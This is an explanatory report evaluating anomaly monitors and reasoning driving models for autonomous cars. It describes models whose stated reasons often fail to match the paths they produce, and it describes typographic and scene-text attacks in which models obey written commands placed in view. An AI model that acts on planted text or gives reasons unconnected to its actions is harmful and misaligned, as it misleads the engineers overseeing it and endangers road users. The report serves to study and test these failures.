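An object detector's uncertainty is likely to be low when a billboard shows a clear picture of a stop sign. The scene's distance from ordinary streets is also small, because nothing in it looks very different from them. The only unusual thing is that the stop sign is a picture on a billboard, and neither measure takes that into account.

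SCOD's 63% on the trucks is probably not an exception, because SCOD was at least partly reacting to a mistake by the car's perception software. The simulated truck was a Tesla Cybertruck, which the software often failed to detect, and that mistake happened to occur in the same scene as the anomaly. Similarly, the strange objects looked rather like cartoons, which helps explain why the distance measure flagged two thirds of them.

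The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two standard detectors. The team set them to raise false alarms on 5% of observations from ordinary drives, while the language model did so on about 32%. With a looser setting, both detectors would have caught more anomalies. The last row of the table allows a fairer comparison because it also includes the ordinary stretches of drives that contained an anomaly. Over all of these observations, the distance measure raised false alarms about as often as the language model but caught only about half as many anomalies.

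The ranking changes when the task is to detect perception mistakes, such as a box in the wrong place or an object with the wrong label. The team loosened the standard detectors until they raised false alarms about half the time. SCOD then flagged 80% of the mistakes and 46% of the correct outputs. The language model flagged 9% of the mistakes and 42% of the correct outputs, so it raised alarms more often when perception was working. It had no access to the car's own detections or their uncertainty, and a scene description that mislabels a car can still sound ordinary. The distance measure also did poorly, flagging 39% of the mistakes and 55% of the correct outputs.

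A car would therefore need both kinds of monitor, and it would have to cope with the false alarms from both.

### A fast check that triggers a slow one

Language models that reason in steps are slow. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) found that answers took an average of 18.9 seconds from GPT-4 and 3.1 seconds from the smaller GPT-3.5. They use a fast check to decide whether the slow reasoning is needed.

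The fast check turns a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers in which similar meanings give similar lists. It then looks for the closest match among embeddings stored from ordinary drives:

anomaly score = −(highest similarity to any stored scene)

The system raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. The team set the threshold by scoring each stored scene against all the others and choosing a value above 95% of the scores. The check ran 20 times a second on a small onboard computer.

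In tests on written scenes, including 840 driving scenarios, this simple comparison beat GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning as long as the stored scenes covered enough of the ordinary things a vehicle encounters. A language model with 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) did about as well as models with 7 billion. Storing many near-identical drives helped less than storing a wide variety of things.

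The slow check then decides whether the anomaly is dangerous. Sinha and colleagues tested this on written scenarios for an air taxi. GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones when it reasoned step by step, and in 65% and 6% when it had to answer immediately.

While the slow check runs, the vehicle follows a path from which it can still reach every fallback. A car might slow down and stay in the lane next to the hard shoulder, so that it can either stop on the shoulder or carry on. In 500 simulated drone flights, a planner that works this way reached the chosen fallback every time. The success rate was 23% for a planner that ignored the delay and 15% for one that began planning an escape only after detecting danger.

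The drone simulation assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds. That assumption matters much more for a car, because a drone can hover while it waits, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a hazard. At 100 km/h, a car travels 42 metres in 1.5 seconds, 86 metres in 3.1 seconds and 525 metres in 18.9 seconds.

The fast check also raises false alarms. By design, about 5% of ordinary scenes exceed its threshold, which at 20 checks a second means one false alarm a second on average. If these were evenly spaced and each triggered a 3.1-second answer, the car would drive normally for about one second in every four. In practice, alarms come in clusters, and a developer could raise the threshold to reduce them, but that would also let more anomalies through.

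### The same simulation, frame by frame

In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025) reused the simulated scenes from 2023 and scored each frame separately. They gave the images directly to GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI. It flagged 12% of the frames with a picture of a stop sign, 30% of those with a traffic light on a truck and 62% of those with a strange object. It raised false alarms on 3% of ordinary frames.

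It may seem that a newer model did far worse than the 94% that Elhafsi and colleagues reported for stop-sign pictures. But one figure counts frames and the other counts whole sightings. If a billboard stays in view for 22 checks and a monitor flags 12% of them independently, its detection rate by sighting is:

1 − (1 − 0.12)²² ≈ 0.94

Both figures could then describe the same monitor. But a model that misses a billboard in one frame will probably miss it in the next, so GPT-4o's true rate per sighting would be lower than this. The studies also used different models, and one gave the model a written list while the other gave it an image. Comparing the two figures therefore cannot establish whether monitors got better or worse.

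Counting by sighting gives a monitor full credit even if its alarm comes in the last half-second, when the car may already have braked. Counting by frame penalises a monitor that warns in good time, because it includes frames in which the billboard is still too far away to read.

GPT-4o's explanations are more revealing than its scores. It classed one stop-sign billboard as normal because the billboard "provides an important safety reminder about stopping". That is reasonable for a human driver, but it ignores the possibility that the car will stop for the picture. In another frame, it correctly flagged a truck carrying a traffic light, but its stated reason was that the vehicle was badly aligned. It treated the traffic light as an ordinary one whose colour it could not see.

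Ronecker and colleagues also built monitors that compare images without using words. The best one outlines each object, compares it with objects stored from ordinary drives and ignores small flagged patches. Over the whole dataset, it flagged 44% of anomalous frames, compared with 33% for GPT-4o, but its false-alarm rate was 17%, compared with GPT-4o's 3%. For stop-sign pictures, it flagged 17% of the anomalous frames and 11% of the ordinary ones, so its alarms did little to distinguish the two. A simpler version that compared square patches of the image flagged 4% of the frames with a stop-sign picture and 41% of the ordinary ones.

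These monitors have the same problem as the Mahalanobis distance. Billboards already appear in the ordinary drives, so a stop sign on one is not visually new. In the truck scene, the patch version sometimes flagged only the unfamiliar Cybertruck, not the traffic light.

### From simulation to real photographs

Loukas and colleagues tested monitors on real images of the twelve failures in their list. Four language models classified all twelve scenes as anomalous. This is weak evidence because the test included no ordinary scenes, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would also have scored twelve out of twelve.

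The test was also easy because the team gave the object detector a list of phrases that already described the anomalies, such as "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights". Once the detector had matched that phrase, the language model had little left to work out. Even so, the confidence scores varied widely, from 14% to 95% for the truck with stop-sign graphics and from 5% to 85% for a traffic officer directing cars by hand.

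Brusnicki and colleagues gave their method, SAVANT, a much larger test on real photographs. SAVANT first asks a vision-language model to describe four layers of the scene in turn: the street, the infrastructure (such as signs and signals), the movable objects and the environment (such as weather and light). The model then uses the image and its four descriptions to decide whether anything is out of place. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a plain yes-or-no question gave a detection rate of 62%. The full method, with automatically tuned prompts, raised the rate to 90% but needed five queries and about 18 seconds per image.

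To make this faster, the team used Gemini to label 9,640 photographs from CODA, a collection of unusual driving scenes. Two people reviewed and corrected 5,078 of the labels. The team set aside 1,020 of these images for testing and used the rest to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its detection rate rose from 48.4% to 90.8%, and its accuracy reached 93.8%. It answered in 0.08 seconds without writing any descriptions.

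The published breakdown suggests that many of the paper's anomalies are not the kind that cause context errors. Reviewers labelled 60.9% of the images as anomalous, so the definition must be much broader than a sign that does not apply. Of the anomalous images, 81.7% have something unusual among the movable objects and 39.7% in the infrastructure, and an image can count in both groups. Some have unusual weather or light, which can make driving harder without changing what any sign means. The paper uses the truck, the billboard and the moon as examples, but it gives no separate detection rate for scenes like these. The 90.8% is therefore good evidence that a small, fast model can learn to recognise a broad class of odd scenes, but only weak evidence that it can catch stop signs on billboards.

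The labels also somewhat favour the small model. Gemini proposed them, and people correcting proposed labels tend to accept borderline ones. The small model may have learned some of Gemini's labelling tendencies, which the test would then have counted as correct.

Half of the test images were anomalous, a far higher share than on real roads. The published figures imply a false-alarm rate of a little over 3%. If one image in 10,000 on a real road were anomalous, then in 10,000 images the model would flag about 0.9 real anomalies and about 320 ordinary scenes, so only about one alarm in 350 would be correct. CODA's ordinary images may be harder for the model than everyday traffic, so the false-alarm rate on real roads may be lower, but it would have to be hundreds of times lower for most alarms to be correct.

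### An observer that answers in half a second

In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (March 2026), Runwal, Gajare and colleagues tested whether a vision-language model could keep up with a moving car. They used Cosmos-Reason1-7B, a model that Nvidia trained for robots, and cut the time per check from about 25 seconds to about half a second on a powerful desktop graphics card. In their design, the model would run once or twice a second alongside the driving software and hand control to a fail-safe system when it detected an anomaly.

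The observer is impressively fast but not yet accurate enough. On video clips like those in the British hazard perception test for learner drivers, it flagged 51 of the 66 five-second windows that contained a hazard (77.3%) and 84 of the 180 that did not (47%), so only 38% of its alarms were correct.

Runwal and colleagues set two targets for a system that could hand over control: at least 80% of alarms should be correct, and it should detect at least 90% of hazards. They count the first target as met because 82.8% of alarms were correct in one of their tests. But that test used still photographs of roads, and 79% of them showed damage such as cracks and potholes. Alarms raised at random would have been correct about 79% of the time. The observer flagged 47% of the damaged roads and 38% of the undamaged ones, so it could barely distinguish them.

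Neither test included misread traffic signals, as the paper acknowledges. The results say more about speed than about context errors.

Compressing the model to save time was also risky. One method, which stores each of the network's weights in four bits, did well on the photographs but reduced the detection rate on video to 10.6%. Testing the compressed model only on photographs would not have revealed this problem.

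The paper suggests that the observer should wait for several alarms in a row before it acts. If it waited for three, and the windows were independent, the rates would become:

false alarms: 0.47³ ≈ 0.10

detections: 0.773³ ≈ 0.46

That removes most of the false alarms but loses more than half of the hazards. The windows overlap, so the real effect on both would be smaller.

### Judging the action as well as the scene

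While these monitors all check whether a scene is odd, the one by Adejumo and colleagues checks whether the car did the right thing in it. First, a vision-language model watches 2.5 seconds of video that end before the decisive action and chooses whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. It then receives a short description of how the car actually moved and compares the two using a fixed rule. For example, if the model chose "continue" but the car stopped, the monitor reports an anomaly.

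The team tested this on 235 generated clips from 15 families of scenes. The car acted wrongly in 110 of them and correctly in the other 125. They compared the method with simply having the same model watch the whole video and give a verdict.

| | Video only | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| Wrong actions detected | 59 of 110 | 85 of 110 |
| False alarms | 9 of 125 | 15 of 125 |

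The two-stage version had a different structure, a rule, and extra information about the car's motion, so the test does not show which of these helped. The team also chose part of the prompt by trying more than 30 wordings on the same 235 clips, so both scores are probably higher than they would be on new scenes.

A variant of the method, in which people had marked the moment of decision in each clip, is more informative about context errors because its results separate needless reactions from ignored hazards. It caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a picture of a stop sign, but only 19 of 40 ignored hazards, such as driving over a fire hose. Ignored hazards are likely to do the most harm. The model was prompted to distinguish physical hazards from pictures of them, which may explain part of the gap. That instruction helps with billboards but not with a hose that looks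 like flat debris.

The rule also treats "continue" and "slow" as compatible, so it does not flag a car that drops from 70 to 50 mph for a billboard. Most of the needless braking that Tesla owners reported was of that kind.

The variant had a median delay of 46.9 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor, during which a car at 100 km/h would travel 1.3 kilometres. The method also judges what the car has already done. It could in principle check the path the car is about to take, but Adejumo and colleagues have not tested that.

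They did test whether extra training would help. When they trained the first stage on some groups of scenes and tested it on others, accuracy was about 73%, lower than without training. When clips from the same scenes appeared in both training and testing, accuracy was 93.6%. SAVANT's 93.8% may be too high for the same reason if similar CODA photographs from the same streets appeared in both its training and test sets.

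### What should a car do when warned?

| Study | What it tested on | One detection is | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhafsi and colleagues | Simulated drives | A whole sighting | 92% | 22% | Not given |
| Ronecker and colleagues, GPT-4o | The same simulation | A frame | 33% | 3% | Not given |
| Brusnicki and colleagues, small model | Real photographs | A photograph | 91% | About 3% | 0.08 s |
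| Runwal and colleagues | Hazard perception clips | A five-second window | 77% | 47% | 0.5 s |
| Adejumo and colleagues, two stages | Generated clips | A clip | 77% | 12% | 47 s in a variant |

The monitor has to identify what is wrong as well as detect that something is, because the car needs that information to choose a response. A car that stopped at every warning would stop for a stop sign on a billboard, which is the error the monitor is meant to prevent. GPT-4o's alarm about the badly aligned truck counts as a detection, but it was a failure by this standard.

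Slowing down, as Sinha and colleagues propose, is a reasonable compromise when warnings are rare. But even a false-alarm rate of 3%, the lowest in the table, means about 216 false alarms an hour at two checks a second. A car that slowed for each of them would brake needlessly far more often than any car whose owners have complained to NHTSA. If a developer would accept one false alarm in 1,000 hours of driving, or 7.2 million checks, the rate would have to fall by a factor of about 200,000. Clustering of false alarms would reduce that factor, but not by nearly enough to make slowing for every alarm acceptable.

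The car could instead use the warning as a reason to ignore a sign. Suppose one in 10,000 of the stop signs that a car detects does not apply to it, and a monitor flags 90% of those and only 1% of the real ones (much better than any result above). After an alarm, the odds that the sign does not apply are:

(1 ÷ 9,999) × (0.90 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 0.009

There is still about a 99% chance that the sign applies, so the car should stop. The result is different if other evidence has already raised doubts. If the sign is missing from the map and moving along a motorway, the odds that it applies might be even before the alarm and 90 to 1 against afterwards, and the car could drive on. A monitor like this is therefore more useful as one source of evidence among several than as an override.

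Asking a remote worker about each alarm would not solve the problem of false alarms either. If each request took 30 seconds, 216 requests an hour would take 1.8 hours of work for every hour of driving. The company would need nearly two remote workers per car, while robotaxis are meant to need fewer than one.

A developer could reduce the number of checks by running the monitor only when the car is about to stop for a sign or signal. If that happens 20 times an hour, a 3% false-alarm rate means one false alarm about every 100 minutes. The monitor would have to answer before the car needs to brake. A car that detects a stop sign 100 metres ahead at 50 km/h needs about 48 metres to brake gently at 2 m/s², which leaves 52 metres, or 3.7 seconds, for the decision. SAVANT's small model and the half-second observer would be fast enough, but GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning and the two-stage monitor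 would not.

This arrangement can catch only needless stops. A car that fails to recognise a fire hose or a closed lane does not plan anything unusual, so nothing would trigger the check. To catch these failures, the monitor has to run all the time, which brings back the false alarms.

Delays and false alarms matter much less after the drive is over. A company could run a slow monitor over recorded video, have people review the scenes it flags, and use the real anomalies for training and testing. A false alarm would then take a few seconds of a reviewer's time, and a 47-second delay would not affect the driving. Brusnicki and colleagues already do something similar, using a slow model and human reviewers to label photographs for a fast one.

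## Do driving models that reason in language do better?

Some developers build the language model into the driving system instead of using it as a monitor. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and text and outputs a path for the car, often with a written reason. If the reason is "keep following the truck, because the lights on it are cargo", the hope is that the model worked out whether the signal applies before choosing the path.

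### From images to a sentence to a path

Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one such model in detail. It uses two forward-facing cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, and a record of the car's recent motion. An encoder turns each image into tokens, the units that a language model processes. For an image of 448 by 280 pixels, with one token for each patch of 28 by 28 pixels, that gives:

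(448 ÷ 28) × (280 ÷ 28) = 160 tokens

This is quite coarse. If the telephoto camera, which covers 30 degrees, supplied an image of that size, a stop sign 50 metres away would span about 12 pixels, less than half the width of a patch.

A language model then processes the image tokens and writes a short reason, typically of about 40 tokens. A smaller network turns all this into a path. It starts with random values for the car's acceleration and steering and improves them in a few steps:

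new values = old values + step size × correction

The network calculates each correction from the images, the car's motion and the written reason. The resulting plan covers roughly the next six seconds, with one acceleration and one curvature for each tenth of a second. The reason influences the path but does not determine it, because the network also receives the images directly.

To teach the model to write reasons, Nvidia used 700,000 video clips, each labelled with what it calls a chain of causation. Each label names a driving decision from a fixed list, such as yielding or stopping at a control point, and only the things in view that led to that decision. These labels come much closer to recording whether a sign applies to the driver than a box labelled "stop sign" does, because they include a stop sign only if it was a reason for the driver's action.

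The same rule leaves out whatever the driver rightly ignored. If the car were behind a truck carrying stop signs, the label would presumably record only that the car followed the vehicle ahead. Because the label would not mention the signs, the model would have to learn indirectly that they did not matter, much as a driving network without language does.

In the last stage, Nvidia used reinforcement learning. The model produced several answers, and training favoured those with higher scores. The scores covered the quality of the model's reasoning, how well it matched the path, and the path itself.

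### A fast network beside a slow one

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that combines a fast network with a slow one. The fast network merges camera, lidar and radar data to find objects and support quick reactions. The slow one is a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and then adapted to driving. Both feed a third network, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path.

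Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead with clear lanes beside it. The fast network may find enough room to pass, but the slow one can add a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. Context errors come from a lack of this kind of judgement.

*Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vanhoucke's slides on Waymo's research, gives an example closer to signs. Asked whether a car can park in a particular spot at 4 p.m. on a Wednesday, a vision-language model answers that it can, for up to an hour. Whether the parking rule applies depends on the time of day, which no detector could find in the shape of a sign. This is a single chosen example, so it doesn't measure accuracy.

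The full networks are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their outputs, a process called distillation. The onboard system mirrors the structure of the large one, and a separate layer checks each path before the car follows it. In another set of slides, Waymo shows the slow network passing "semantics, rationales & text tokens" to the network that generates the path. Waymo's published account omits the slow network's delay and how the system resolves disagreements between the two networks. Waymo (2026) described the design again in August, also in general terms.

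### Did writing reasons improve the driving?

Nvidia compared Alpamayo-R1 with a version that it trained on the same clips to output only a path.

| Measure | Path only | With written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Path error, ordinary test clips | 0.834 m | 0.794 m |
| Path error, difficult clips | 0.994 m | 0.868 m |
| Simulated drives that left the drivable area | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Simulated drives with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |

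The first two rows come from open-loop tests, in which the model proposes a path for a recorded scene and its proposal doesn't affect what happens next. The error is the average distance between the proposed path and the one the human driver took. The gain was larger on the difficult clips, which supports the idea that reasoning helps most in unusual scenes. But a third version, which named its manoeuvre without giving a reason, reached 0.928 metres on those clips, so about half of the gain came from naming the manoeuvre rather than explaining it.

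An average distance is also a poor measure of context errors. Suppose a model wrongly brakes at 2 m/s² for a billboard while the human driver kept a steady speed. After *t* seconds the model is *t*² metres behind the human, which averages 12 metres over six seconds. If it did this in one clip out of 100, its average error would rise by 0.12 metres, about as much as the whole gain on the difficult clips. A reader of the table could not tell whether the model had stopped making such errors or had steered a little more accurately everywhere.

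The scoring hides them further. The model proposed six paths per clip, and only the closest one counted. If each path had an independent 50% chance of stopping for the billboard, the chance that at least one drove on would be:

1 − 0.5⁶ ≈ 98%

A real car can follow only one of the six.

The last two rows of the table come from closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions change what it sees next. The team chose 75 difficult 20-second scenes for their dense traffic rather than for odd signs. The fall from 17% to 11% is about four or five scenes, and the fall from 4% to 3% is about one, well within the stated uncertainty. Other vehicles and pedestrians followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, and a needless stop on a clear road would not have counted as either kind of failure.

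Reinforcement learning made a bigger difference to close encounters, but mostly because Nvidia rewarded safety directly. In a separate test of a small version of the model, the close-encounter rate fell from 6.9% to 5.8% when training rewarded only better reasons. The rate was 6.2% when training rewarded both better reasons and agreement, and 3.7% when a safety reward was added to those two.

Later models have done well on questions about driving scenes. Nvidia reports that Alpamayo 2 Super, released in August 2026, came first among nearly 40 models on the LingoQA test, 23.2 points ahead of GPT-4o. These are Nvidia's own results, and a model that answers a question about a scene correctly can still choose a bad path.

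### Tests on rare scenes

Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) is a dataset meant for these situations. It contains 4,021 driving clips, about 12 hours in all, of events that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. It scores a proposed path by human raters' preferences instead of by its distance from the recorded path, which is fairer because there are often several good ways to pass an obstacle. But the test is still open-loop. A model that brakes too late gets a low score and then a new clip, so it isn't tested on the situation its late braking would have caused.

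Waymo used the dataset for a public challenge in 2025. As *Alpamayo-R1* notes, the winner was Poutine, a reasoning model refined with reinforcement learning. That is encouraging for the approach, but entrants also differ in size, training data and methods, so the win does not show how much the written reasons helped. Waymo held no formal challenge in 2026, but its *Challenges* page says the leaderboards remain open.

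The sample scenes in Waymo's *End-to-End Driving* include a flock of birds, a deer at night, a fallen scooter and a car driving against traffic at 70 mph. With these hazards, the usual mistake would be to react too late. Waymo (2025) also mentions construction zones during marathons, where a car must work out which lanes and signals apply. None of the examples is a sign that a car should ignore, so a high score would be weak evidence that a model handles billboards and cargo correctly. Adejumo and colleagues included signals carried as cargo in their scenarios, but they used the scenarios to test monitors rather than driving models.

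Better clips would not be enough either. Nvidia considers open-loop evaluation, in which the model's decisions don't affect the recorded scene, no longer sufficient for models that reason. A good test of whether a model can tell when a stop sign applies would put the same sign on a post, a billboard and a school bus, let the car drive, and have the traffic behind it respond.

### Does the stated reason produce the action?

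Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced Alpamayo in January 2026 and said of a car using it that "in every single scenario, it tells you what it's going to do" (Eastern Eye, *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo AI platform for self-driving cars, partners with Mercedes*). That would be very useful to an engineer who wants to know why a car stopped for a billboard, if the text gives the real reason.

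In Nvidia's own tests, the model's stated reason often did not match the path it produced. Before reinforcement learning, the two agreed in 62% of cases. At one stop sign, the text described stopping and then accelerating, but the path stopped halfway and never resumed. When training rewarded only the quality of the reasons, their score rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but agreement fell to 53%. Adding a reward for agreement raised agreement to 85%.

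In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four released models from the outside. In one test, they took the scenes where a model's text committed to left or right and checked which side its path ended on.

| Model | Dataset | Path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
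| AutoVLA | PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |

The two Alpamayo models did no better than chance, but this test is coarse and probably somewhat unfair to them. Their texts often describe a small nudge around an obstacle, and a car that nudges right and then returns to the middle of its lane may well end up slightly to the left, especially on a bend. Nvidia got its 85% with a different version of the model and a check that compared the whole manoeuvre with the text.

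In a second test, the team kept the images the same but changed the text, for example from "nudge right" to "nudge left", and measured how far the path moved. They subtracted the movement caused by a harmless rewording and expressed the result as a percentage of the movement caused by blanking the cameras. Changing the meaning had an effect of 14% to 19% for Alpamayo-1.5, but averaged only about 3% for AutoVLA and a fourth model, ORION. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler had a larger effect on those two, about 16%, so the presence of text mattered more than its meaning.

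AutoVLA's path nearly always matches its text but hardly depends on it. Both can be true if the model derives the text and the path separately from the images, just as a passenger who can see the road could describe every turn correctly without steering.

The team also erased from the images the object that a model had given as its reason. The model's new text no longer mentioned the object, which suggests that the reasons reflect what is in the images. But the new path did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left, while its path stayed about the same.

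Developers have a good reply to part of this criticism. One of the edits replaced a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian with a claim that the way was clear. A car that can see the pedestrian ought to ignore that claim, so a path that depends only weakly on the text may be safer. Writing reasons during training could also improve a network even if the text has little influence while the car is driving. But Manalu and colleagues cite earlier researchers who found that planning could remain strong without any written reasoning, and who proposed that the text was a "byproduct". Whether the text helps in training or is only a byproduct, it would be a poor guide to what went wrong. Waymo could not settle whether its cars in the Bay Area had failed to recognise a work zone or had given it too little weight, and a written reason would help answer that question only if it had shaped the path.

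### Can a moving car wait for a reason?

Delay ruled out several of the monitors, but it is a much smaller problem for a model that writes one short sentence. On a workstation graphics card, Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds to produce a path with a reason and 29 without. At 100 km/h, the extra 70 milliseconds is:

27.8 × 0.07 ≈ 1.9 metres

Each of the 40 tokens takes about 1.75 milliseconds, so a 400-token paragraph would take 0.7 seconds, during which the car would travel 19 metres. That delay is too long when a child runs into the road but short enough for many signs. The 3.7 seconds available in the earlier stop-sign example would be enough for about 2,000 tokens.

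Computers in cars are usually slower than the card in that test. Nvidia's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduces Alpamayo 2 Edge, a smaller model for the company's in-car computer. The AI-generated summary on that page gives a delay of 160 to 190 milliseconds. The model saves time by writing a reason only when one is needed, but it has to recognise those cases. A stop sign on a billboard may look so much like an ordinary stop sign that the model brakes without reasoning.

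Pairing a slow network with a fast one avoids the wait, because the fast one drives while the slow one reasons, but the correction may come late. If the fast network starts braking at 3 m/s² for a sign carried on a truck, and the slow one takes a second to identify the sign as cargo, the car will have slowed by 3 m/s, or about 7 mph. That is a much smaller error than a full stop, but the driver behind still has to react. This design is better suited to a burning vehicle visible from far away than to an officer who suddenly raises a hand.

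### Words without authority

A driving model that can read may correctly read the word "stop" on a café's board, or "keep left" on the back of a van, and treat the words as an instruction. Earlier detectors could be misled by a picture of a sign, but a language model could in principle respond to any sentence in view.

Models that can read may also be misled by text in a scene. In 2021, OpenAI reported that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as an iPod after someone stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on it. Security researchers have since reported that models controlling simulated vehicles and small robots can follow written commands placed in the scene. These were deliberate tests on research systems, so they do not show how often a production car would obey stray text.

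Alpamayo-R1 receives its navigation instructions and camera images as a single sequence of tokens. Nothing in that format distinguishes orders from scenery, so the model has to learn the difference in training. A separate layer that checks each path, like Waymo's, may not help much if the model confuses the two, because a needless stop on a quiet street can pass a collision check.

Ignoring all text would be worse, though. Drivers have to act on signs such as "road closed" or "no turn on red", which the six Waymos that drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix failed to do. A language model may also learn more easily than a detector that the words on a café's board are meant for customers, because it has been trained on so much writing about cafés. Developers could test this with pairs of scenes that contain the same words, once on a worker's sign and once on an advertisement. The model should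 stop only for the worker's sign.

### Results on public roads

No company appears to have published evidence that a reasoning model reduced context errors on public roads. Waymo's low crash rates reflect the whole system, including its lidar, maps and remote staff. Its account of the foundation model does not compare cars with and without the slow network. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) describes that account as an attempt to build trust after the deaths of several pets.

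The record since then is mixed at best. Waymo published its account in December 2025, describing the foundation model as powering its driver. After that, its cars drove into the flooded road and the closed freeway lanes. A burning vehicle with clear lanes beside it poses much the same problem as an empty lane behind a row of cones. Waymo has not said whether the slow network missed these closures, raised a warning that the rest of the system outweighed, or was not running in those cars.

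Nvidia has reported less road experience. *Alpamayo-R1* describes city drives in a test vehicle without human intervention, but gives no mileage. Kundu, in *Nvidia's Alpamayo AI platform for autonomous cars*, reports that the Mercedes-Benz CLA would be the first passenger car to use Alpamayo, as driver assistance. But according to IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026), the newly released models are used to train smaller ones and do not run directly in vehicles. The CLA's software may therefore have learned from a reasoning model but not write out any reasons itself. Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz extended their partnership in October 2026 and now plan Level 4 limousines, according to Zurvas (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines*.

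A company with a large fleet could measure the effect fairly cheaply. It would count errors per encounter, with stopped school buses for instance, in cars with the slow network switched on and in similar cars with it off. If the error rates were *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of encounters needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference would be roughly:

7.84 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

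Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% would take about 2,300 encounters in each group. Switching off a safety feature around children would be hard to justify, so Waymo would probably start with recorded encounters and compare what each version would have done at the moment of decision. It already has programs that search its driving logs for poor decisions, so it may well have most of the data it needs.
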